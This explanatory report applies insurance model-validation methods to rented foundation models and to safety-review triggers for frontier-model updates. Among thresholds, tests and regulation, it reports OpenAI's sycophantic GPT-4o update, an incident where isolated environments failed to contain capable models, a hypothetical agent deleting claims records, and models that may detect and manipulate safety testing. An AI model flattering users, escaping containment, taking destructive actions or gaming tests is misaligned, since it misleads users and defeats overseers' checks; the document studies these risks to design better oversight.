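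| Check on each refresh | Limit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, data sources, vendor versions and code | Same as the reference version | File a new model |
| PSI for each variable | 0.1 | Investigate before release |
| Actual-to-expected ratio for the latest three months | 0.92 to 1.08 | Investigate before release |
| Average premium of any large group, compared with last month's version | 2% | Investigate before release |
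| Total premium, or average premium of any large group, compared with the reference version | 5% | File for review |
| Average premium of any smaller group, compared with the reference version | 10% | File for review |
| Age of the reference version | 12 months | File for review |

For the three-month check, the insurer fits the model without data from those months and then predicts them. They contain about 1,250 claims, so the check can reveal only large errors. Its limits are wide enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at about 0.5% a month. The insurer compares premiums by running both versions on the same current policies, so a change in its mix of customers does not affect the result.

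Suppose the marriage coefficient starts at −0.15 and moves by 0.02 each month. As in the earlier filing example, married drivers pay 60% of premiums, and the insurer adjusts its base rate to keep total premiums the same.

| Version | Marriage coefficient | Married drivers, compared with reference | Unmarried drivers, compared with reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.15 | | | Reviewed |
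| Refresh 1 | −0.13 | +0.8% | −1.2% | Release |
| Refresh 2 | −0.11 | +1.6% | −2.4% | Release |
| Refresh 3 | −0.09 | +2.4% | −3.6% | Release |
| Refresh 4 | −0.07 | +3.2% | −4.8% | Release |
| Refresh 5 | −0.05 | +4.0% | −5.9% | File for review |

Every monthly step is well under 2% and total premiums never change, so only the comparison with the reference version stops refresh 5. Refresh 4 stays in use while the state reviews the filing. If the state approves refresh 5, it becomes the new reference version and the count starts again.

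If a good update were blocked for a three-month review and the trend continued, the insurer would be charging unmarried drivers about 5% more than its newest estimates supported. The 5% limit also allows a group's premiums to rise by about 10.5% between two permitted versions, if one is 5% below the reference and a later one is 5% above it.

Some changes would require a filing even if every price stayed within its limits. They include a new variable, a vendor's change to a roof or credit score, a different length of claims history and any change to the protocol. The insurer would also have to report any known error it had decided not to correct.

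After release, the insurer would keep last month's version and the reference version ready to run. Each month it would price 1,000 stored test customers with the reference version and check that the premiums matched the originals. If a new version broke a stop limit, a named manager outside the modelling team would restore the previous version the same day and tell the state.

The state would receive twelve short summaries a year and at least one full filing, instead of twelve full filings. Before agreeing, it should ask the insurer to test the protocol on its last three years of data. If the limits would have blocked none of the 36 refreshes, even in months when prices moved sharply, they are probably too loose. If the limits would have blocked most of the refreshes, the protocol would save neither side much work.

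## Where the methods fail for foundation models used by insurers

The monthly protocol works for a pricing model because the insurer controls the model and every version predicts claims. If an insurer rents a foundation model, the vendor decides when the model changes, and the output may be a paragraph of text that the insurer can't check against later claims. Insurers can still validate some uses, mostly those where the model does one narrow job and someone can check the answer.

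### What insurers use the models for

Insurers use foundation models mainly to process text. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators that underwriters usually use AI to turn documents into structured data and that claims adjusters use it for summaries, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). Agentic AI, which takes a series of steps towards a goal without human input at each one, was mostly in early pilots. The agents Imsirovic had seen in use generally did low-stakes work, such as answering common questions.

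Some insurers plan more ambitious uses. Allstate, for example, intends to give customers a personal AI agent, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026).

Figures on insurers' use of AI often combine old and new techniques. In a survey the NAIC published in May 2025, 84% of 93 health insurers said they used AI or machine learning, a category that included ordinary predictive models. The NAIC's new draft questionnaire counts generative and agentic models separately from GLMs, so regulators should eventually have better numbers.

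Imsirovic cited a review by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that could make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers in general, so they are better evidence of what an insurer could connect to its claims system than of what insurers have connected so far.

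### What breaks at each step of validation

Suppose the car insurer uses its rented language model to flag adjusters' notes that mention an injury and to write a short summary of each claim.

A flag is right or wrong, but a summary has no single target. One summary might omit an old back injury, while another might include it and get the date wrong. The insurer cannot calculate an actual-to-expected ratio for either. It can ask reviewers to grade the summaries, but then it has to check the reviewers too. Say two reviewers each accept 90% of summaries and agree on 85% of them. That sounds reliable, but two people who accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

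(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Perfect agreement would score 1. With grades this noisy, the insurer would struggle to tell whether a new version wrote better summaries than the old one. A second language model could grade the summaries more cheaply and perhaps more consistently, but it might have the same weaknesses as the first, and the insurer would need to validate it too.

Open-ended output also makes it hard to compare versions. For a GLM, the disruption analysis shows how many premiums changed and by how much. After a language model update, nearly every summary would be worded differently, so the share of changed outputs would be almost useless to the insurer. Someone would have to notice that "no surgery planned" had become "surgery not yet planned" and know that the difference could be worth $50,000.

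A rate reviewer starts with the training data, but developers of foundation models rarely let customers inspect theirs. The insurer therefore can't find out whether the model learned about injuries from court records, medical forums or something else. The lack of access also undermines back-tests. If the insurer asks the model to estimate the cost of a 2023 lawsuit from the notes available in 2023, the training data may include news reports of the verdict, and the insurer can't check. An actuary can prevent this leak in a GLM by fitting it only to earlier claims.

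Public test questions may be in the training data too. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of contamination. The insurer's own notes make a better test, provided its contract bars the vendor from training on them.

### Different answers from the same version

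Even a fixed version of a model can give different answers to the same question. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. They used settings that should always select the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and eight with another.

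The variation came from how servers group requests. The size of the group affects the order of the arithmetic, which produces tiny rounding differences that can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. An insurer that rents a model usually can't control how the server groups requests or runs the calculations.

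This variation makes small changes between versions harder to detect. Suppose the injury flag changes on 2% of notes when the insurer runs the same version twice, and on 3% when it compares the old version with a new one. With 1,000 notes, the extra percentage point is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 notes, it is about 4.5 standard errors. The insurer should therefore run the old version twice before an update, because otherwise it has no baseline for judging the 3%.

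A foundation model's performance also depends on how it is set up. Imsirovic described a test in which the AI Security Institute gave frontier models ten times as much compute for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise change how its system behaves by rewriting the prompt, adding a database or giving the model permission to update claim files. The "version" that the insurer validates therefore has to include the compute, prompt, databases and permissions as well as the model.

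### Updates by the vendor

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, provided early evidence of changes between versions. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code.

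Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability. An early draft of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would appear to have lost its ability to identify primes. They were right about ability, but insurers still have to worry about changes in behaviour, because stray formatting marks that a person could ignore may break software that passes the model's output to a claims system.

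**OpenAI's GPT-4o update.** On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2.

The update combined several changes, including newer data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought each change was beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

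The update passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test cases, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to support their concern. It released the update because of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

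By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical results looked good.

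An actuary would recognise the mistake of letting good average results outweigh a specific warning. An insurer whose customer-service staff used ChatGPT would have been switched to the faulty version without notice and kept it for several days. A dated version accessed through OpenAI's API would have stayed the same.

**Anthropic's infrastructure faults.** A dated version does not guarantee stable quality, however. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described faults that had made its Claude models worse in August and early September. None of the faults came from retraining:

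| Fault | What happened | Scale or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | The system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents | 0.8% of requests from August 5, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | A faulty server setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
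| Wrong word choice | New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next word | From August 25; Anthropic reversed the change for one affected model on September 4 and another on September 12 |

A routine change to how the company balanced traffic between servers made the first fault worse. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the affected period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had repeated problems while others had none.

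Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the live system.

An insurer's checks would probably have missed the first fault as well. Suppose the insurer tests 300 stored notes every night and normally finds nine errors, a rate of 3%. If the wrong servers had an error rate of 10% and handled 16% of requests, the insurer would expect about three more errors a night, which is roughly one standard deviation of the nightly count. If those servers handled 0.8% of requests, it would expect one extra error about every six nights.

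**The pace of releases.** Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. An insurer that needed five working days to test each one would spend 20 of those 35 working days on testing. It would not have to adopt every release, and one of the four was initially open only to selected users. But vendors eventually retire old models, so skipping releases only postpones the work.

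### How supervisors have responded

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, their current bank guidance on model risk. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that many financial firms had used as a template. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing of reviews depends on the model, including how often and how much it changes.

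That flexibility would suit foundation models, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves controls for both to each bank's own risk management. A claim summary would fit badly even without the exclusion, because the guidance defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

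Bank guidance that leaves out a fast-changing technology avoids setting rules that would soon be out of date. But a bank now has detailed advice on validating an old credit-scoring model and almost none on validating the language model that reads its loan applications. Insurers that borrow from bank guidance have the same gap.

State insurance regulators' guidance on AI has covered generative AI from the start. The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which states can adopt, says insurers should have a written programme for governing AI and states that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made with it. It suggests contract terms that let insurers audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. It largely leaves insurers to decide how often to retest a vendor's model.

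In March 2026, 12 states began piloting an NAIC questionnaire about insurers' AI. Most selected one to ten insurers and two selected more, according to NAIC minutes and slides (2026). Some states used the questions in formal examinations, and others sent them as a survey. The NAIC later renamed the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law (PYMNTS, *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*).

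The lessons the NAIC reported during the pilot were mostly about the questionnaire. Regulators found that AI use varied widely between insurers and lines of business, and that some questions and definitions were unclear. The fifth draft, from August 2026, clarified the difference between an AI model and the larger system around it, added a request for an inventory of models, and included a question about how insurers oversee models from vendors.

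On the draft form, insurers report each high-risk model's version number, the date it went into use, the date it was last tested and how they monitor drift. An examiner could learn a lot by comparing the last test date with the date of the vendor's latest update, but the form doesn't include the update date. Insurers also set the criteria for high risk, so a summary tool they consider low-risk might never appear on that part of the form.

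Imsirovic's account suggests that many insurers would struggle to answer the questions. When asked whether written procedures were becoming common, he said he had not seen much documentation. The answer he heard most often about governance was that a human was "in the loop". AM Best does not collect this information systematically, so his impression comes from conversations, though he talks to many insurers.

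*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reported that trade groups heavily criticised the tool before the pilot began. Regulators planned two more rounds of comment in the autumn and aimed to consider the final version at the NAIC's Dallas meeting, scheduled for November 14 to 17 (NAIC, 2026).

In August 2026, the NAIC was still developing a framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers (S&P Global, 2026). Under a December 2025 draft, these companies would register with state insurance departments (Tam, Curtiss and Khajaei, 2025, *NAIC Report 2025 Fall National Meeting*). Registration would not be a licence, and insurers would still have to check their vendors, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

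A register would help regulators find the company that sold a model to an insurer, but that company may itself rent a foundation model from another company. If the car insurer buys claims software from a small firm that rents its language model from a large AI developer, the developer can change the model without the insurer or the firm knowing. To be useful in such cases, the register would need to list the developer and the model version as well as the software firm.

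Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their models with version control, explain material changes and monitor for drift. However, the rule concerns external consumer data and models that use such data, so it may not cover a language model that reads only the insurer's own claim notes.

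In December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Insurers would also need a way to stop unauthorised AI actions.

### Four partial remedies

Many vendors let customers pin a dated version, which stays the same until the vendor retires it. Pinning prevents surprises like the GPT-4o update and gives the insurer a specific version to validate. It would not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because those were in the servers, and the model's name and training stayed the same.

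A pinned model version is also available only until the vendor retires it. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time to test a replacement model that summarises claims, but it would be too short if the model's output fed into a filed price and the state took 90 days to approve the change, as in the earlier example.

An insurer can keep a model version indefinitely, even after the developer retires it, by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, on its own computers. With the right software, it can also get identical answers on every run. However, it must maintain the servers itself, which Anthropic's engineers had trouble with for several weeks, and may have to accept a less capable model.

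The insurer can ask the vendor for notice before any update. Imsirovic warned that rights to test a model and to hear about important changes can be hard to obtain, and a small insurer has little bargaining power with a large AI developer. If the contract covers only "material" changes, the vendor decides what is material and may misjudge, as OpenAI did when it expected its April update to be subtle. The insurer would do better to ask for notice of every change to the model, its default settings or its standing instructions.

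No contract can produce notice of a fault that the vendor has not found. The insurer therefore needs its own tests as well.

**A fixed test set for each task.** The insurer can collect, say, 1,000 old notes, have experienced adjusters mark which ones mention an injury, and run every new version on them. It should compare the versions note by note. Suppose the results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
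|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 945 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 20 |

On the same 1,000 notes, the old version made 30 errors and the new one 45. The gap between the two error rates, 3.0% and 4.5%, is about 1.8 standard errors if they are compared without pairing the notes, just short of the usual threshold for significance. McNemar's test uses only the 35 notes on which one version was right and the other wrong. The new version was wrong on 25 of these and the old version on 10. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

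The test set can reveal only the kinds of mistakes its designers thought to test for, which is how OpenAI missed sycophancy in a model update. The insurer should therefore add a case whenever an adjuster reports a new kind of mistake. It should also let adjusters try the new version freely and give them the authority to delay it. The test set needs new notes from time to time, because hold-out data becomes less reliable with repeated use and claims change.

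The most effective remedy is to give the model a narrower task with an answer that can be checked. The insurer could ask for the date of the injury and the exact sentence that mentions it, instead of a summary of the notes. Ordinary software can then confirm that the sentence appears in the notes and that the date falls within the policy period. This catches invented quotations, though the model could still misread a real sentence or overlook a second injury.

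Omissions are harder to find. Suppose the model reads 10,000 notes a month and flags 1,000 of them, all correctly. An adjuster checks 300 of the other 9,000 and finds no missed injuries. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9,000 could still mention an injury, which is 90 notes. The model could therefore be missing about 8% of all injuries (90 out of 1,090). To lower that figure to about 2%, the adjuster would have to check roughly 1,300 unflagged notes and again find nothing.

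Human review of the output needs testing as well. Imsirovic asked whether reviewers have the information, time and authority to question a result. An insurer can test its reviewers by planting 50 wrong summaries among the real ones, with safeguards to keep them out of actual decisions. If adjusters catch only 20 of them, human review is a weak control.

The remedies work much better for some uses than for others:

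| Use | What the insurer can check against | Can it validate each version? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a date or diagnosis code | The original document | Yes, within days |
| Flagging injury notes | Adjusters' labels, with samples of unflagged notes | Yes, if the samples are large enough |
| Scoring injury severity for reserves | Payments on closed claims, using the notes as they stood at the time | Partly, since training data may reveal some outcomes |
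| Summarising claims for adjusters | The facts in the file and reviewers' grades | Partly, since omissions and emphasis are hard to grade |
| Answering customers' open questions | Approved answers and policy wording | Only for the questions in the test set |
| Paying claims or changing cover as an agent | Records of each action | Each step perhaps, but not every sequence of steps |

Validation also covers only one insurer at a time. If 30 insurers rent the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day, much as similar assumptions led long-term care insurers to make the same errors. Each insurer should have a backup, such as a second vendor or a plan to return the notes to adjusters, and should test it occasionally.

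For agents, limits on what the system can do matter more than its test scores. At the August meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov compared a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which staff can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. An insurer could let an agent pay car-damage claims of up to $500, log every payment, and require a person to approve larger claims. If the agent wrongly paid 200 claims before anyone noticed, the insurer would lose at most $100,000. The agent should not have permission to delete claims records.

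## Which frontier model updates should trigger a new safety review

Only the developer knows in advance that a foundation model will change, so any duty to review an update has to fall on the developer. Under most current rules, the developer also decides whether the update is big enough to need a review. Compute thresholds mainly determine which models the rules cover. An update to a covered model rarely crosses one, so thresholds usually can't replace the developer's judgment with an objective test.

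Developers usually build a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, the developer trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The Decoder reported that developers increasingly update models without full retraining, so a useful trigger for a new safety review has to cover changes in post-training as well as pretraining.

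### The current triggers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months instead of with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by the AI or of automated AI research.

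The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May has more triggers. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its examples are post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

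That last exemption comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code allows lighter treatment of a model that resembles one the developer has already assessed. The Act uses training compute to decide which models it covers, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

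The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version relies on "critical capability levels" instead of these numerical triggers. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety review before external launch, and some models that could speed up AI research need a review before large-scale internal use.

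According to TensorFeed's summary, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

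New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York will require large developers to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Framework or law | Main triggers | What the developer judges |
|---|---|---|
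| Anthropic | Elapsed time, capability, risk from internal use | Whether a model is "significantly" more capable or risky |
| OpenAI | Capability, changed use, incidents, elapsed time | Whether a change is material |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Capability, release stage | Whether a model has reached a critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Compute for coverage, then capability, use, incidents and elapsed time | Whether a model is similar to one already assessed |
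| California SB 53 | Compute for coverage, then release of a new or modified model | Whether a modification is substantial |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute and revenue for coverage, then incidents | Whether an event is a reportable incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's size for coverage, then elapsed time | Less, once annual audits begin |

### Why compute is a poor sign of change

Developers can count compute easily and estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the main pretraining run, partly because recounting after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical. California also counts later training, but this makes little difference to a single update.

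Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²⁴ for each post-training update. Each update adds about 1.7% of the original compute, and only the 41st would take the total past the 10²⁶ threshold. If the original training had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would have been above the threshold from the start, so no update could cross it.

Those small additions can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason probably adds more capability per operation than further pretraining does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticizes nearly every major regulation in force or in draft for assuming that larger pretraining runs are the main source of progress.

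*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The compute total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong. Another user in that discussion pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most". California's law may therefore cover those models but miss other highly capable ones.

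Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left a July 2026 incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Under its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

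A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but it too would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. A lower threshold also wouldn't identify which updates to the covered models were important.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has the same weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss, along with other measures, to set limits that they would cross only after meeting safety milestones. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its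 reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create new alignment problems.

Regulators can still use compute and revenue to decide which developers to supervise, much as the NAIC reserved most of its model reviews for the largest insurance groups. But they need other criteria to decide which updates to examine.

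### Testing the other triggers on past updates

An actuary would test a definition of material change on updates that have already happened, as the Dutch central bank suggested for insurers' thresholds. The three Sonnet scores allow a small test of a capability trigger. Suppose a rule required a review after a rise of more than eight points:

| Model | Score | Rise since previous model | Rise since Sonnet 3.5 |
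|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | 130 | | |
| Sonnet 3.6 | 133 | 3 | 3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 140 | 7 | 10 |

Only the comparison with the first model would trigger a review. The eight-point limit is invented. Anthropic also ran the tests under varying conditions, which may account for some of the rise. A general index can also hide the changes that matter most for safety, since a model could gain two points overall and become much better at hacking.

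Anthropic's trigger handles gradual improvement fairly well. The company compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, so unanalysed gains add up until they become significant. However, a short analysis in each release's documents would reset the comparison. The reference version should change only after a full review, and the EU code's exemption for similar models needs the same safeguard.

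OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case for trigger rules. The main problem was the model's behaviour, so a rule based only on significant capability gains would probably have missed it. OpenAI's current wording is broad enough to cover such a change if the company recognises that it undermines the earlier risk assessment, but in 2025 the company expected the update's effects to be subtle. A behavioural trigger therefore needs measurable limits, set before anyone sees the results, such as a maximum increase in how often the model endorses harmful plans.

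Elapsed time works as a backstop because it prompts developers to look again at an unchanged model after people have found new ways to use it. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound because better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model. But six months is a long interval when Google can release four models in seven weeks. A developer that always planned to launch something more capable within a month could also use OpenAI's second exemption at every check. The new model would get its own report, but millions of people might still be using the old one.

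The remaining weakness is that the developer decides what words such as "significantly" and "materially" mean. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy linked defined capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if the protections were not ready. Critics such as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describe flexibility as the basic principle of the newer design. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

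Anthropic's argument for flexibility is fair, and it resembles the case for broad actuarial standards. But developers can have flexibility without approving their own definitions. Under Solvency II, the supervisor must approve each insurer's definition of a major change. California already requires large developers to publish how they identify a substantial modification, and it could also require the state to approve their methods.

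### Reviews before release

Insurance regulators can usually wait to review a model until an insurer wants to use it, because a pricing formula cannot overcharge anyone during development. A frontier model, however, can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

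OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Containment is the main protection during research. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it and adds protections against misuse before the public uses it.

Some of OpenAI's other triggers apply during research. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A month earlier, the company had paused its largest planned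 run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

An actuary would like the stage trigger because it is easy to verify whether staff have access to a model, whereas experts could disagree about whether the model is significantly more capable. The review also happens when stopping is relatively easy.

Stage reviews can miss a post-training update to a public model if the developer treats the result as the same model and releases it straight to users. A rule could prevent this by sending every new set of trained parameters back to the research stage, where the depth of the review would depend on how much had changed. New tools, permissions or default instructions would need a separate trigger, because they leave the parameters unchanged.

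### An update file for a post-training change

Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a model in January after a full review. The developer then post-trains the model every month to improve its performance on long programming tasks, and in April wants to release version 4.

A short update file could borrow the comparison of old and new models, the list of changes and the disruption analysis from insurers' rate filings, and the cumulative limit from Solvency II. In this invented example, "available now" means that an outsider could obtain the information from public sources or by using the model:

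| Item | Entry for version 4 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Version 3, and version 1 as the reference | Available now |
| Public programming test | 71%, up from 69% for version 3 | Available now, if version 3 is still accessible |
| What changed | New programming tasks and a new reward signal; same filters and tools | Available only to the developer |
| Compute added since version 3 | 10²⁴ operations | Available only to the developer |
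| Hacking test without safeguards | 98 of 200 tasks solved, up from 92 for version 3 | Available only to the developer |
| Cumulative change on that test | Up from 80 tasks for version 1 | Available only to the developer |
| Attempts to get round restrictions | None in 5,000 test tasks | Available only to the developer |
| Users affected | 2 million programmers whose tools can run code; 300 companies with looser filters | Available only to the developer |
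| Other people affected | Possible victims of attacks that use the model | Not yet measurable |
| Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test | Unknown | Not yet measurable |
| Change in the chance of a catastrophe | Unknown | Not yet measurable |

Suppose the rule requires a full review if the hacking score rises more than four percentage points above the previous version's or more than eight above the reference version's. Version 1, the reference version, scored 40%, and the next three monthly versions scored 43%, 46% and 49%. Version 4 is only three points above version 3, but it needs a full review because it is nine points above version 1.

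Comparing a new version with version 1 can also reveal a slow trend that month-to-month comparisons miss. Suppose version 4 solves 14 tasks that version 3 failed and fails eight that version 3 solved. A split that uneven could easily be chance. But suppose version 4 also solves 26 tasks that version 1 failed three months earlier, and fails eight that version 1 solved. If those two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

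The model made no attempts to get around restrictions in 5,000 independent tasks, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 0.06%. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 600 attempts daily. This estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

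The insurance method is least suited to analyzing who an update affects. An insurer can reprice every current policy and list each customer who will pay more. However, a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may have no connection with the developer whose model helped the attacker. The developer can count the users who gain a capability and estimate how many have weak safeguards, but it cannot yet calculate an expected loss from those numbers.

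Automated tests could produce much of the file. The developer would still have to keep version 1 running, list the faults it had decided not to fix, and have someone write a description of the changes. That description matters most when an update combines several changes, as the GPT-4o update did.

### Safety fixes that cannot wait

Developers can reasonably object that a compulsory review would delay safety fixes. If attackers are using a newly discovered trick to get weapons instructions from a model, waiting two weeks for a review could do more harm than releasing a slightly faulty patch.

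An expedited path would let the developer release the fix immediately and complete the review afterwards. New York already allows this for revised credit-scoring models, but requires a summary within 45 days of first use. The deadline for frontier models should be shorter, perhaps 14 days, because a fault can reach every user at once.

The path also needs limits, since a developer could describe almost any update as a safety fix. It could cover only restoring a version that has already passed review, tightening a filter or permission, and retraining that doesn't raise scores on dangerous-capability tests. A patch that also improved the model's programming ability would go through the ordinary process. If the later review found a serious problem, the developer would have to withdraw the fix or restrict the model in some other way.

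Retraining carries the most risk of the three, because a change meant to stop one behaviour can affect others. A filter is usually easier to remove. The developer could therefore release a filter on the first day and take longer over a retrained model.

### Finding enough reviewers

Few regulators could examine every update themselves. If five developers each updated one model a month, they would produce 60 updates a year. At four weeks per full review, a team of specialists would need 240 weeks to review them all. If the limits required full review for a quarter of the updates, the total would fall to 60 weeks. It would return to 240 if the EU and three US states each repeated the same 15 reviews.

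Shared reviews would avoid this duplication. One team could establish the technical facts, and each authority could then apply its own law to them, as states do with the NAIC's reports. A single analysis could also cover several similar models, which Anthropic's policy already allows.

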